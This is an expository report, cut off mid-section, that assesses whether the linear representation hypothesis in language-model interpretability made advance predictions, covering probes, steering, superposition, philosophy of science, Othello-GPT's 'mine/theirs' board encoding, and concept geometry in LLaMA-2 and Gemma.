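# Predictions of the linear representation hypothesis and how they fared

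## What does the hypothesis claim, and what counts as predicting a result in advance?

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that a neural network represents a property of its input, such as the language of a sentence, as a direction in the space of its internal activity. The more strongly the property is present, the farther the activity lies along that direction. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models rely heavily on this conjecture. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar for the phrase and found five papers up to 2022 and 612 up to December 2025. A substantial fraction of the work they reviewed assumes the hypothesis to justify a method.

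Other papers do test the linear representation hypothesis, and many report success. How strongly their results support the hypothesis depends partly on whether anyone predicted them in advance. Checking this requires an exact statement of the hypothesis and a standard for what counts as a prediction.

### Activations, features and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. This list is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, often thousands of them. Most current language models are transformers, in which a running activation vector called the residual stream passes through the whole network, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use,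 such as the text being in French.

Suppose a toy network has activations of only two numbers. It represents "French" along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "question" along the direction (0.8, −0.6). Both directions have length one, and they are perpendicular. For a text that is strongly French (strength 3) and mildly a question (strength 1), the activation is

3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.6, 1.8).

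Multiplying the activation by the French direction, number by number, and adding the results gives the strength of "French": 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3. This operation is the dot product, written x · r. The dot product with the other direction gives the strength of "question": 2.6 × 0.8 − 1.8 × 0.6 = 1. Inspecting 2.6 and 1.8 separately would reveal neither feature, because each number mixes both.

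*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that popularised the hypothesis under its present name, writes the general case as the same kind of sum. Each feature has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The paper adds two qualifications. First, the features are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from features to activations is linear. Second, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which leaves considerable latitude in applying the hypothesis.

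Elhage and colleagues expected networks to represent features as directions partly because of how networks are built. Linear functions make up the vast majority of a network's computation. If one layer stores a feature along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step, whereas a nonlinear code would take several layers to decode. They conceded that nonlinear codes are possible but judged them generally inefficient.

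The other reason was a series of findings going back to word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language systems used to represent single words. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". That suggests there is a direction from male to female that can be added to any male word. The regularity turned out to be less consistent than its fame suggests. According to Lee and colleagues, one popular set of word vectors scored 75% on the analogy test its makers used but below 30% on a larger one published in 2016. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) found the standard test flawed, though its replacement measures still showed that several kinds of word vector encode linguistic regularities.

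### Some features, all features, single directions

The claim that networks represent features as directions can be about some features or all of them. Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguished these two readings in a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He thought the weak reading (some features) was well supported but the strong reading (all features) was speculative, because examples of linear features, however many, don't show what the rest of the network is doing. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that *the strong feature hypothesis is wrong* would have been a better title.

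The word "direction" is also ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who had co-written the 2022 paper, conceded that its definition had combined two claims. The first is that every feature is a single direction. The second is that the activation for two features together is the sum of their separate contributions, and that a more intense feature gives a longer vector in the same direction. The second claim could hold even if one feature occupied a whole plane, a possibility that Engels and colleagues had just argued for in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), using days of the week arranged in a circle. Olah cared much more about the second claim. He wrote that most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features need a plane, but that if adding and scaling fail, it is "back to the drawing board". *From Data Statistics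 to Feature Geometry* (2026) still reports no consensus on the correct formulation of the hypothesis.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish another pair of claims within the hypothesis, one about how features are stored and one about how they are read. Linear representation means that the activation is f = Az, where z lists the feature strengths for a text and each column of the matrix A is the direction along which the network writes one feature. Linear accessibility means that each feature i has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation, bᵢ · f, is within a small error of the true strength zᵢ for every text in the relevant set.

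Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. If, for example, the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular, then a text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Taking the dot product with the cat direction gives 2.6, which is too high because the happy feature contributes 0.6. The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives exactly 2 because it is perpendicular to the happy direction. A good probe only needs the reading vector for one feature to be nearly perpendicular to the writing vectors of the others. In an extreme construction, Garg and colleagues show that the vectors for writing and reading the same feature can be almost perpendicular to each other. So a researcher who has trained an accurate probe has learned where to read a feature, but may have learned little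 about where the network wrote it. If all the vectors must have length one, the two directions converge as the error shrinks.

### Four operations on a direction

Nearly all the evidence comes from four simple operations, two for finding a direction and two for interfering with one.

A linear probe is a classifier that reads a property from activations by a weighted sum and a threshold. The researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, French and English for instance, and fits weights w and a constant c so that

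w · x + c > 0

for the French texts and not for the English ones. The test that matters is accuracy on texts that played no part in the fitting, because a probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit even random labels. High accuracy on fresh texts shows that the information is there to read. It does not show that the network reads it. Lee and colleagues put this as a distinction between the formation of a representation and its use, and complain that the literature often conflates them.

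The difference of means takes less fitting. Average the activations on one class of inputs, average them on the other, and subtract:

r = mean(class 1) − mean(class 2).

If the French texts average (5, 2) and the English texts average (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0). Dividing this difference by its length gives the unit vector (1, 0).

Directional ablation removes an activation's component along one direction, to test whether behaviour depends on it. For a unit vector r,

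x′ = x − (x · r) r.

For x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the dot product is 3, so the component along r is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 4). The researcher then runs the rest of the network on the altered activation and checks the output. If the model used that direction to tell French from English, it should now have trouble doing so, while abilities that depend on other directions should remain.

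A steering vector is a vector v that the researcher adds to the activations while the model runs, in order to push its output towards some property:

x′ = x + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the push. With v = (4, 0) and α = 0.5, the activation (3, 4) becomes (5, 4), which in the example is further into the French region. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) says the method is based on the linear representation hypothesis. It also warns that directions in real models can change between layers or languages, and that the effect of a longer push may level off.

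Ablation and steering can provide evidence that a network uses the information it represents, which probing alone cannot, but neither is conclusive by itself. An ablation may have no effect because the network keeps a second copy of the information elsewhere, and a large enough steering vector may change the output by pushing activations outside the range that ordinary text produces. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives formal versions of the hypothesis that connect to probing and to steering, and links them through a special way of measuring angles.

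Lee and colleagues want researchers to make the hypothesis falsifiable by specifying a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of inputs. The claim about formation is that some weighted sum of the activations recovers the feature with an error below a tolerance chosen for the purpose. The claim about use is that a specified intervention produces the corresponding change in the output. This divides the broad hypothesis into many narrower ones, each of which can fail without refuting the others.

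### More features than dimensions

A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand. A language model presumably represents far more properties than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces contain an enormous number of such directions.

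Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference between them. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have pairwise dot products of −0.5. If each represents a feature and only one feature is active, at strength 1, its own reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero, as a common component of neural networks does, removes this interference completely. But if two features are active together at strength 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. The arrangement therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on sparsity in small networks trained on artificial data. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, it represented only the two most important,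 at right angles. As the features became sparser, their networks began to represent extra ones along directions that were no longer perpendicular.

Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions superposition needs. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. If the network can use any decoding procedure, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If each feature must be readable by a dot product, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed in the first case and nearly quadruples it in the second. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. This answers the objection that a model represents too many features to give each its own direction. The result shows only that superposition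 is possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks use it.

Because superposition spreads features across neurons, researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope each direction will represent one intelligible thing, whereas a neuron often represents several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a one-layer transformer.

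The hope that these directions will be intelligible goes beyond the linear representation hypothesis. Smith points out that a network could store everything it uses along directions, in superposition, and many of those directions might still mean nothing to a person. His example is the counter in a programming loop, which does a definite job inside a program without corresponding to anything in its input or output. Intelligibility is an auxiliary assumption, a further claim needed to derive a testable prediction from a hypothesis. If the prediction fails, the auxiliary assumption may be wrong rather than the hypothesis.

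### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science say that a theory predicts a result if nobody had verified the result when the theory was built, and accommodates it if somebody had. Many people feel that prediction deserves more credit. Patrick Maher's 1988 paper *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* lists Leibniz, Huygens, Whewell, Popper and Kuhn among those who agreed, and Mill and Keynes among those who did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) covers the long debate, and several of the arguments apply to neural networks almost unchanged.

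Karl Popper complained that defenders of Marx's theory of history and of psychoanalysis could explain anything, because they adjusted the explanation after the event. He held that a scientific theory forbids some outcomes and can therefore be refuted. Lee and colleagues raise the same complaint against the weak form of the linear hypothesis. If a feature is plainly nonlinear, a defender can answer that the hypothesis covers only "some" features and this is not one of them. The strong form is much easier to refute, and is better in that respect.

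Imre Lakatos thought Popper's picture was too simple, since scientists rarely abandon a good idea at the first contrary result. They keep a hard core and adjust a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses around it. Lakatos approved of this, provided that each adjustment led to some new prediction. Olah made such an adjustment in 2024, when he dropped the requirement that features be one-dimensional after others had reported features that seemed to need more than one dimension. This looks like a retreat, although the 2022 paper had already promised an appendix on such features, which never appeared. The revised definition also makes predictions that could turn out to be false. If intensity is length, then making a multidimensional feature weaker must shrink its whole shape towards a common point, and a change of meaning must appear as a change of angle.

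Dates alone are an awkward standard for what counts as a prediction. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, and nobody thinks that makes his explanation worthless. Elie Zahar and John Worrall therefore argued that what matters is whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory. Philosophers call evidence that was not used this way "use-novel", whatever its date. Worrall later put the point in terms of free parameters, the details that a theory's core leaves open. For example, the wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of sodium light, but a physicist can compute it from the bright and dark fringes in an experiment. Those fringes support the wave theory with that wavelength only if there is independent support for the general wave theory. If the physicist then uses the same wavelength to predict the result of a second experiment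 correctly, that result supports the theory without this condition.

The linear representation hypothesis has many free parameters: the layer, the definition of the feature, the method for finding the direction, and the length of the steering vector. Suppose a researcher tries a probe at forty layers with three definitions of "honesty" and reports the best of the 120 results. The researcher used that score to choose the layer and the definition, so it can't independently test them. If the same direction then works on a new set of texts with everything fixed, that result is a prediction in Worrall's sense, even if both tests were run on the same day.

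Maher defends prediction with an example about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, writes down the results, and adds a guess that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 outcomes before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Almost everybody trusts the second person more about the last toss. Maher explains this by arguing that such a long run of correct predictions is very good evidence of a reliable method. A single person guessing blindly would have a one in 2⁹⁹ chance of getting all 99 right.

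The opposing view is that it doesn't matter whether a theory came before or after a result, because the logical relation between them is the same either way. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent ground for it, and that the support credited to the prediction really comes from that ground. Some hypotheses built to fit the data are also very well supported by it. Deborah Mayo gives the example of a class's average test score, which is calculated from the students' scores and could hardly have better support. Even Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denies that the time-order of theory and evidence matters.

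The sceptics are probably right that predicting a result in advance does not in itself make the evidence stronger. But an outsider cannot see how many layers a researcher tried or how often the definition of a feature changed along the way, and a recorded forecast limits how much of this adjusting could have happened. Most critics of prediction could accept this modest case for it. It also means that a result without a forecast may be excellent evidence, if we can tell in other ways that the test could have failed.

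### Four questions and four verdicts

These arguments suggest four questions to put to any claimed success or failure of the hypothesis.

1. Is there a dated statement? Somebody must have put the expectation on record before the result was known, in terms that the result could have contradicted. A recollection in the paper that reports the result is weak evidence of this.
2. Does the expectation follow from the hypothesis or from an auxiliary assumption? That a probe will find a feature somewhere in a model is close to the hypothesis itself. That the same direction will work in another language, or mean something to a human reader, takes extra premises.
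3. Did a rival view expect otherwise? The philosopher Alan Musgrave proposed that a consequence of a theory is novel only if the best available competitor does not share it. If those who believe in nonlinear codes would have expected the same result, it cannot decide between the camps.
4. Would the result have appeared anyway? Mayo calls a test severe when a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it. Random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, for instance, so to find two concept directions nearly perpendicular is not yet to find much.

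A prediction is confirmed if it was on record beforehand, could have failed, and agreed with the tests over the range it covered. It is confirmed in part if it held for only some of the models, features or measures in that range, or if the effect was real but clearly smaller than predicted. It failed if the tests contradicted it. A prediction that failed because of an auxiliary assumption still counts as failed, though the hypothesis itself may be unaffected. The last verdict, "no advance prediction found", applies when a result fits the hypothesis but no earlier statement of the expectation has been found. A later search of old papers and forum posts could overturn this verdict.

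The arithmetic of king and queen falls under that last verdict. The 2013 paper reports the expectation that similar words would lie close together and that words could resemble each other in several ways at once. But it uses the words "somewhat surprisingly" to introduce the finding that simple addition and subtraction of word vectors could lead from one word to another.

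## Was the board in Othello-GPT represented linearly, as had been predicted?

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Unlike the king and queen arithmetic, this case seems to include a prediction made in advance. Two researchers reportedly disagreed about what was inside the network, and later experiments supported one of their views.

### The game and the first probes

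In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can change squares on the far side of the board, and a square can change colour several times in a game.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, with activations of 512 numbers, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The input was only the list of squares played, with nothing about the board, the colours or the rules. On new games the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained on no games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still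 had an error rate of only 0.02%.

To test whether Othello-GPT's activations contained the board position, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly. The best, at layer three, got 20.4% of squares wrong, compared with 26.7% for a linear probe on a network with random weights. A non-linear probe, with one extra layer of simple units between the activation and the answer, reduced the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error of about 25% on the random network, so the probe was not just computing the board from the moves by itself.

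Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used this information. Starting from a real position, they altered the activations in many small steps until the non-linear probe decoded a board with one disc flipped. They repeated this at each later layer. The network then tended to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that no legal game could produce. Li and colleagues took the probe results to suggest that any internal representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form".

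### Two opposed expectations

This seemed to be evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. The linear probe's failure alone might have meant that the network had no meaningful representation of the board, but the interventions showed that the non-linear probe had found something that affected the network's moves.

Nanda's March 2023 blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, gave a different answer. He saw two ways to explain the results. Either the network had a truly non-linear code and could compute with it directly, or it stored simpler features linearly and the probe calculated the colours from those. He had leaned towards simpler features, but thought the interventions were moderate evidence for a non-linear code.

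Nanda reports that Chris Olah had "pre-registered the prediction" that the probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the network had learned a truly non-linear one. Both co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, so this was not a disagreement between supporters and opponents of the linear hypothesis.

The record of this exchange is second-hand. Nanda says he learned of it after his own work, and he introduces its content with "I gather". He also thanks Olah and Wattenberg for comments on the work, so they probably had a chance to correct him. The closest source to a first-hand account is *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), from Olah's own team at Anthropic. It says the hypothesis made a prediction that went against the evidence of the time and that Nanda then validated, and it calls the episode "perhaps the strongest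 evidence yet from a Popperian perspective". But it was written after the result and gives neither the wording nor the date of any forecast by Olah, and neither seems to be public.

### From one neuron to "mine" and "theirs"

Nanda started by looking at individual neurons rather than trying new probes, and noticed that some of them fired on every other move. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 seemed to fire on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colors were reversed. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases the opponent has a disc on D1 and the player about to move has one on E2. This would be a strange arrangement for a neuron to detect if black and white were the basic properties.

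That suggested the network might record each disc as "mine" or "theirs" rather than as black or white. The network has to predict moves for both sides, and the rules are the same for each, so recording discs this way would let it use one set of rules on every turn. Nanda later found that Haoxing Du had observed the same thing in networks that play Go.

### Why no linear probe can read a product

A linear probe for a disc's colour can fail even if the network records who owns the disc and whose turn it is, which together determine the colour. For an occupied square, let s be +1 when white is to play and −1 when black is. Let m be +1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 when it belongs to the opponent ("theirs"). If w is the disc's colour, with +1 for white and −1 for black, then w = s × m.

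| To play | Owner of the disc | s | m | w = s × m | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 | white |
| White | theirs | +1 | −1 | −1 | black |
| Black | mine | −1 | +1 | −1 | black |
| Black | theirs | −1 | −1 | +1 | white |

Suppose the network writes s along a direction a and m along a direction b, so that the relevant part of the activation is

x = s a + m b.

A linear probe with weights v and a constant c computes

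v · x + c = αs + βm + c,

where α = v · a and β = v · b. It has to give a positive number in the two white cases:

α + β + c > 0 and −α − β + c > 0.

It also has to give a negative number in the two black cases:

α − β + c < 0 and −α + β + c < 0.

Adding the two white conditions gives 2c > 0, and adding the two black conditions gives 2c < 0. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights works, regardless of the amount of data. On a plot of s against m, the white cases lie at two opposite corners of a square and the black cases at the other two, so no straight line separates white from black. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

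A non-linear probe can manage with two extra units. Write ReLU(z) for a unit that outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Then

ReLU(s + m) + ReLU(−s − m)

equals 2 when s and m have the same sign and 0 when they differ. Subtracting 1 gives a positive number for white and a negative number for black every time. Apart from a choice of sign, this is the operation that programmers call exclusive or, or XOR. Nanda guessed that the non-linear probe of Li and colleagues had learned to do just this.

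The linear probes' accuracy also fits this account. Roughly half the squares in the data were empty, and emptiness is easy to read because a square never becomes empty again once somebody has played there. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 75% of the time, which is close to what the linear probes achieved.

A network could still make colour readable to a linear probe by computing the product itself and writing the answer along a third direction. Othello-GPT apparently does not do this, but whether language models do it with other pairs of features matters for probes of truthfulness.

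### Testing the new features

If the account is right, a probe for white discs should work on positions with white to play alone, where s = 1 and so w = m, and also on positions with black to play alone, where w = −m. The directions for the two sets should be opposite.

Nanda trained one probe on odd-numbered moves and another on even-numbered moves. Each was nearly perfect on its own set, and their directions were almost exact negatives of each other. The probe for black's turns also worked fairly well on white's turns once he reversed its output, though it made more mistakes in the corners. He left out the first and last few moves of each game, where the network behaved oddly, so his probes' task was slightly easier than that of Li and colleagues' probes.

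Next he changed the activations. For a unit vector r pointing from "theirs" to "mine" for some square, he replaced the activation x with

x′ = x − (1 + k)(x · r) r,

which turns the coordinate along r into −k times its old value and leaves everything else alone. If x = (3, 4), r = (1, 0) and k = 1, the result is (−3, 4). On his first attempt, with k = 1 after layer 4, the predicted moves changed to suit the flipped disc. The earlier method had needed a search through the non-linear probe at one layer after another, whereas this was a change to one number at one layer.

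Nanda got his main results in about twenty hours, and he calls the interventions the weakest part of the work. He did only a handful of case studies, had to adjust k (anywhere from 0 to 16) and sometimes the layer, and found that flipping two discs at once worked less well than flipping one. Newly legal moves also didn't become as likely as ordinary legal ones. In his examples, legal moves had log probabilities of about −2 (14%) and illegal ones about −11 (0.002%), and an edit might raise a move from −11 only to −4 (2%).

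In December 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg published a more systematic test in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the network that Li and colleagues had trained and tested the probes on 1,000 new games. Linear probes for black, white and empty were never more than 75% accurate. With the labels changed to mine, yours and empty, linear probes reached 99.6%, slightly better than the non-linear probes for colour. Always guessing the most likely state of each square at that point in the game would have scored 61.8%.

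For the interventions, they changed the owner of one disc in each of 1,000 positions. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they compared those with the network's eight most likely moves, and counted as errors every illegal move the network included and every legal move it missed. The average was 2.72 errors with no intervention, 0.12 with the search through the non-linear probe, and 0.10 with simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction. This is much better evidence than Nanda's case studies. However, they added the direction at every layer, and they report in an appendix that editing too few layers did not work.

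The network also linearly represented which discs the latest move had flipped, which it had not been explicitly trained to track. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one flipped disc cut the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. Some of the network's attention heads, which copy information from earlier moves, attended only to moves by the player about to move, or only to the opponent's. A network that codes discs by owner could use such heads.

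From about move 30 onwards, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses shortcuts as well as the board late in the game, when few squares remain empty and most of those are legal. Editing the network's internal board still changed its moves at that stage, with 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without an edit.

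A second team, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), reached much the same result in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, after training its own models with one to eight layers. In the largest model, linear probes for colour stayed at about 75% accuracy, while linear probes for ownership reached 99.5%.

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues |
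|---|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Non-linear; black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | not tested |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | not tested | 99.6% | 99.5% |

*Best accuracy at any layer of the eight-layer network.*

The interventions of Hazineh and colleagues had more mixed results. They edited one layer at a time, which worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers did not change the moves, although probes could read the board almost perfectly there. Their explanation is that the network no longer uses the board state by that point. In a one-layer network, they could read the board linearly but found no sign that the network used it. A network with four layers and one attention head behaved much like the full-sized one. The linear code was therefore present everywhere they looked, but the next move depended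 on it only in some cases.

Wong (2025), in *othello gpt 1*, repeated the probing on a six-by-six board and a smaller network, with 256-dimensional activations. A linear probe distinguished the opponent's discs from the player's own with 99.1% accuracy. This extends the finding to a new setting, although the source is one person's blog. Other researchers have since used board-game networks to evaluate sparse autoencoders, because the correct features there are known.

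### Did a change of features rescue the hypothesis?

A sceptic could say that the natural features of an Othello board are black and white discs, and that the hypothesis implied a linear probe would find them. On this account, when the probe failed, a believer replaced those features with others for which a linear probe worked. In the comments on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith says that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the general hypothesis from counterexamples, and that this is "a common move". He was not discussing Othello, but his description seems to fit this case.

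In a trivial sense, researchers can always find a property that is represented linearly, because any direction in activation space is a perfect linear representation of the property "has a large dot product with this direction". If that counts as a feature, no experiment could refute the hypothesis.

Nanda and colleagues concede part of the point, writing that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". They give an example that Wattenberg contributed. Suppose a network that models physics has a neuron whose value is 9 when two objects are 3 metres apart, and 16 when they are 4 metres apart. One researcher might call this a non-linear representation of distance, while another might call it a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity.

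According to Nanda, Olah predicted that the probe was calculating the colours from other features, which the network stored linearly. The change of features was therefore part of his forecast and not an explanation added afterwards. But he apparently did not say what the other features would be, which made the forecast much easier to confirm than to refute. If Nanda had spent his twenty hours and found nothing, Olah could have replied that the right features had not yet been found.

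Nanda got the idea for the labels "mine" and "theirs" from how neurons fired, and the symmetry of the rules gave him a separate reason to take it seriously. He did not try one set of labels after another until a probe scored well. In Worrall's terms, the definition of the feature was a free parameter, which Nanda fixed with one kind of evidence and then tested with another. The probe scores were therefore a real test of the new features, because the probes could have failed, as linear probes of the same kind had on the same activations with the other labels.

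The new features also led to predictions that the old ones did not. If colour had been the basic property and its code truly non-linear, no one would have had reason to expect two nearly opposite directions on alternate turns, or that reversing one coordinate would make the network play as though a disc had changed sides. The definition was also already fixed when Hazineh and colleagues trained their own networks. This is the sort of adjustment Lakatos approved of, because it led to new predictions that came out right, which is far more impressive than a better probe score alone.

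When Olah dropped the one-dimensional requirement in 2024, he argued in Anthropic's July update that the Othello result still supported the hypothesis. He reasoned that a probe for a single property chosen in advance will find a direction for it even if that direction is part of a multidimensional feature. For the same reason, the Othello result can't show that every feature is one-dimensional. It is also weak evidence on whether a more intense feature is represented by a longer vector, since a disc is either mine or theirs. And it doesn't test superposition, because two directions for each of 64 squares is only 128 directions, which fit easily into 512 dimensions without overlapping.

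Wattenberg seems to have come to accept the linear representation hypothesis in general. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), he and Fernanda Viégas, another of Li's co-authors, wrote that growing evidence supports it.

This report rates the Othello prediction *confirmed*, based on Nanda's account of what Olah had said. If a dated document were required, the rating would be "no advance prediction found", though the experiments would be just as good. The prediction covered one small network trained on a game with exact rules, where researchers could check every square against the true board. Nanda regards any extension to language models as speculative.

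## Did the geometry derived from formal versions of the hypothesis appear?

Olah based his forecast about Othello-GPT on a general idea of how networks compute. Other researchers have turned the linear representation hypothesis into formal definitions and proved what follows from them, including the angles we should find between concepts. These predictions are precise, but they can come true for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

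### Perpendicular concepts

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from two vectors. The last layer outputs a context vector λ at the end of the text so far, and each token in the vocabulary has a fixed unembedding vector γ. A token's probability is proportional to exp(λ · γ), so a larger dot product makes the token more likely.

Park and colleagues (2023) define a concept by pairs of words that differ in only one respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". If the model represents male versus female as a direction, γ("queen") − γ("king") should be parallel to γ("woman") − γ("man"). They prove that this direction then works as a probe, and that a corresponding direction among the context vectors works as a steering vector.

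Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are an example, since English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". Park and colleagues wanted the directions for such concepts to be perpendicular, but training does not determine the angles. If we halve the first number in every unembedding vector and double the first number in every context vector, each dot product λ · γ stays the same, and so does the model's output, but the angles between the unembedding vectors change.

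They therefore looked for a way of measuring angles that makes separable concepts perpendicular. They assumed that a random word's value on one concept says nothing about its value on a separable one. For example, learning that a word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derived a replacement for the dot product,

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) describes how the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary spread out. Using this formula is equivalent to "whitening" the space, which means rescaling it until the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction, and then measuring ordinary angles. Suppose the vocabulary has a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a dot product of 3 and an angle of 53 degrees between them. Whitening halves the first number, giving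 (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. The assumption leaves one free parameter per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without having a principle for the choice.

Researchers tested 27 concepts, each represented by word pairs, on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether that pair pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the male-to-female direction to the model's representation of "Long live the" moved "queen" to the top of its predictions and pushed "king" out of the top five.

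Most pairs of concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the new formula, and the exceptions mostly made sense, such as the overlap among ten concepts about verbs. But the ordinary dot product gave somewhat similar results, which surprised Park and colleagues. Their formula did improve on it in places. For instance, the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many separable concepts under the dot product, but much less under the new formula. They also tried an arbitrary inner product as a control, and it showed no sensible pattern. However, they built it from a matrix with no negative entries, which tends to make even unrelated vectors look aligned, so it was a weak control.

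The parallel word pairs are accommodation, because people had known about them since 2013 and the paper cites them as motivation for its definition. The perpendicular directions are closer to a prediction. The formula uses the spread of the vocabulary and none of the 27 concepts, so the concepts were use-novel evidence in Worrall's sense. But the derivation and the test appeared in the same paper, so the verdict is *no advance prediction found*.

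### Categories and their members

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to concepts like "animal", which has no natural counterpart in the way that "king" has "queen". It added the requirement that moving the context towards "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal words and bird words.

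Adding a vector v to the context changes the log-odds of one token over another (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by v · (g₁ − g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the tokens' whitened vectors. For the odds of "dog" against "eagle" to stay the same, both words must have the same dot product with the animal vector. So must every other animal word, while words for other things have a dot product of zero. The common value for animal words also fixes the length of the animal vector. Two of the relations that follow are

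animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

animal · (bird − mammal) = 0.

For example, the vectors animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 1, 0) and bird = (2, 0, 1) satisfy both. The mammal and bird vectors are far from perpendicular because both contain the animal vector. The theory represents a category with several members, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one member at each corner.

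Park and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma-2B, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each concept, they fitted a vector to 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for other words, and the averages were close to these values. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words scored close to 0. The method could have failed on the held-out words, and did fail when the vectors were shuffled, so the results are good evidence that the directions exist.

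They also reported that each parent concept was nearly perpendicular to the difference between child and parent, as predicted. In a steering test, adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by nearly 170. The average change for reptiles against mammals was only −0.06, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds for individual pairs of words often changed by a factor of about three. The steering test is less independent evidence than it seems, because the change in log-odds depends only on dot products between the steering vector and the word vectors, whatever the context, and so measures the same geometry again.

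### The same shapes from nonsense

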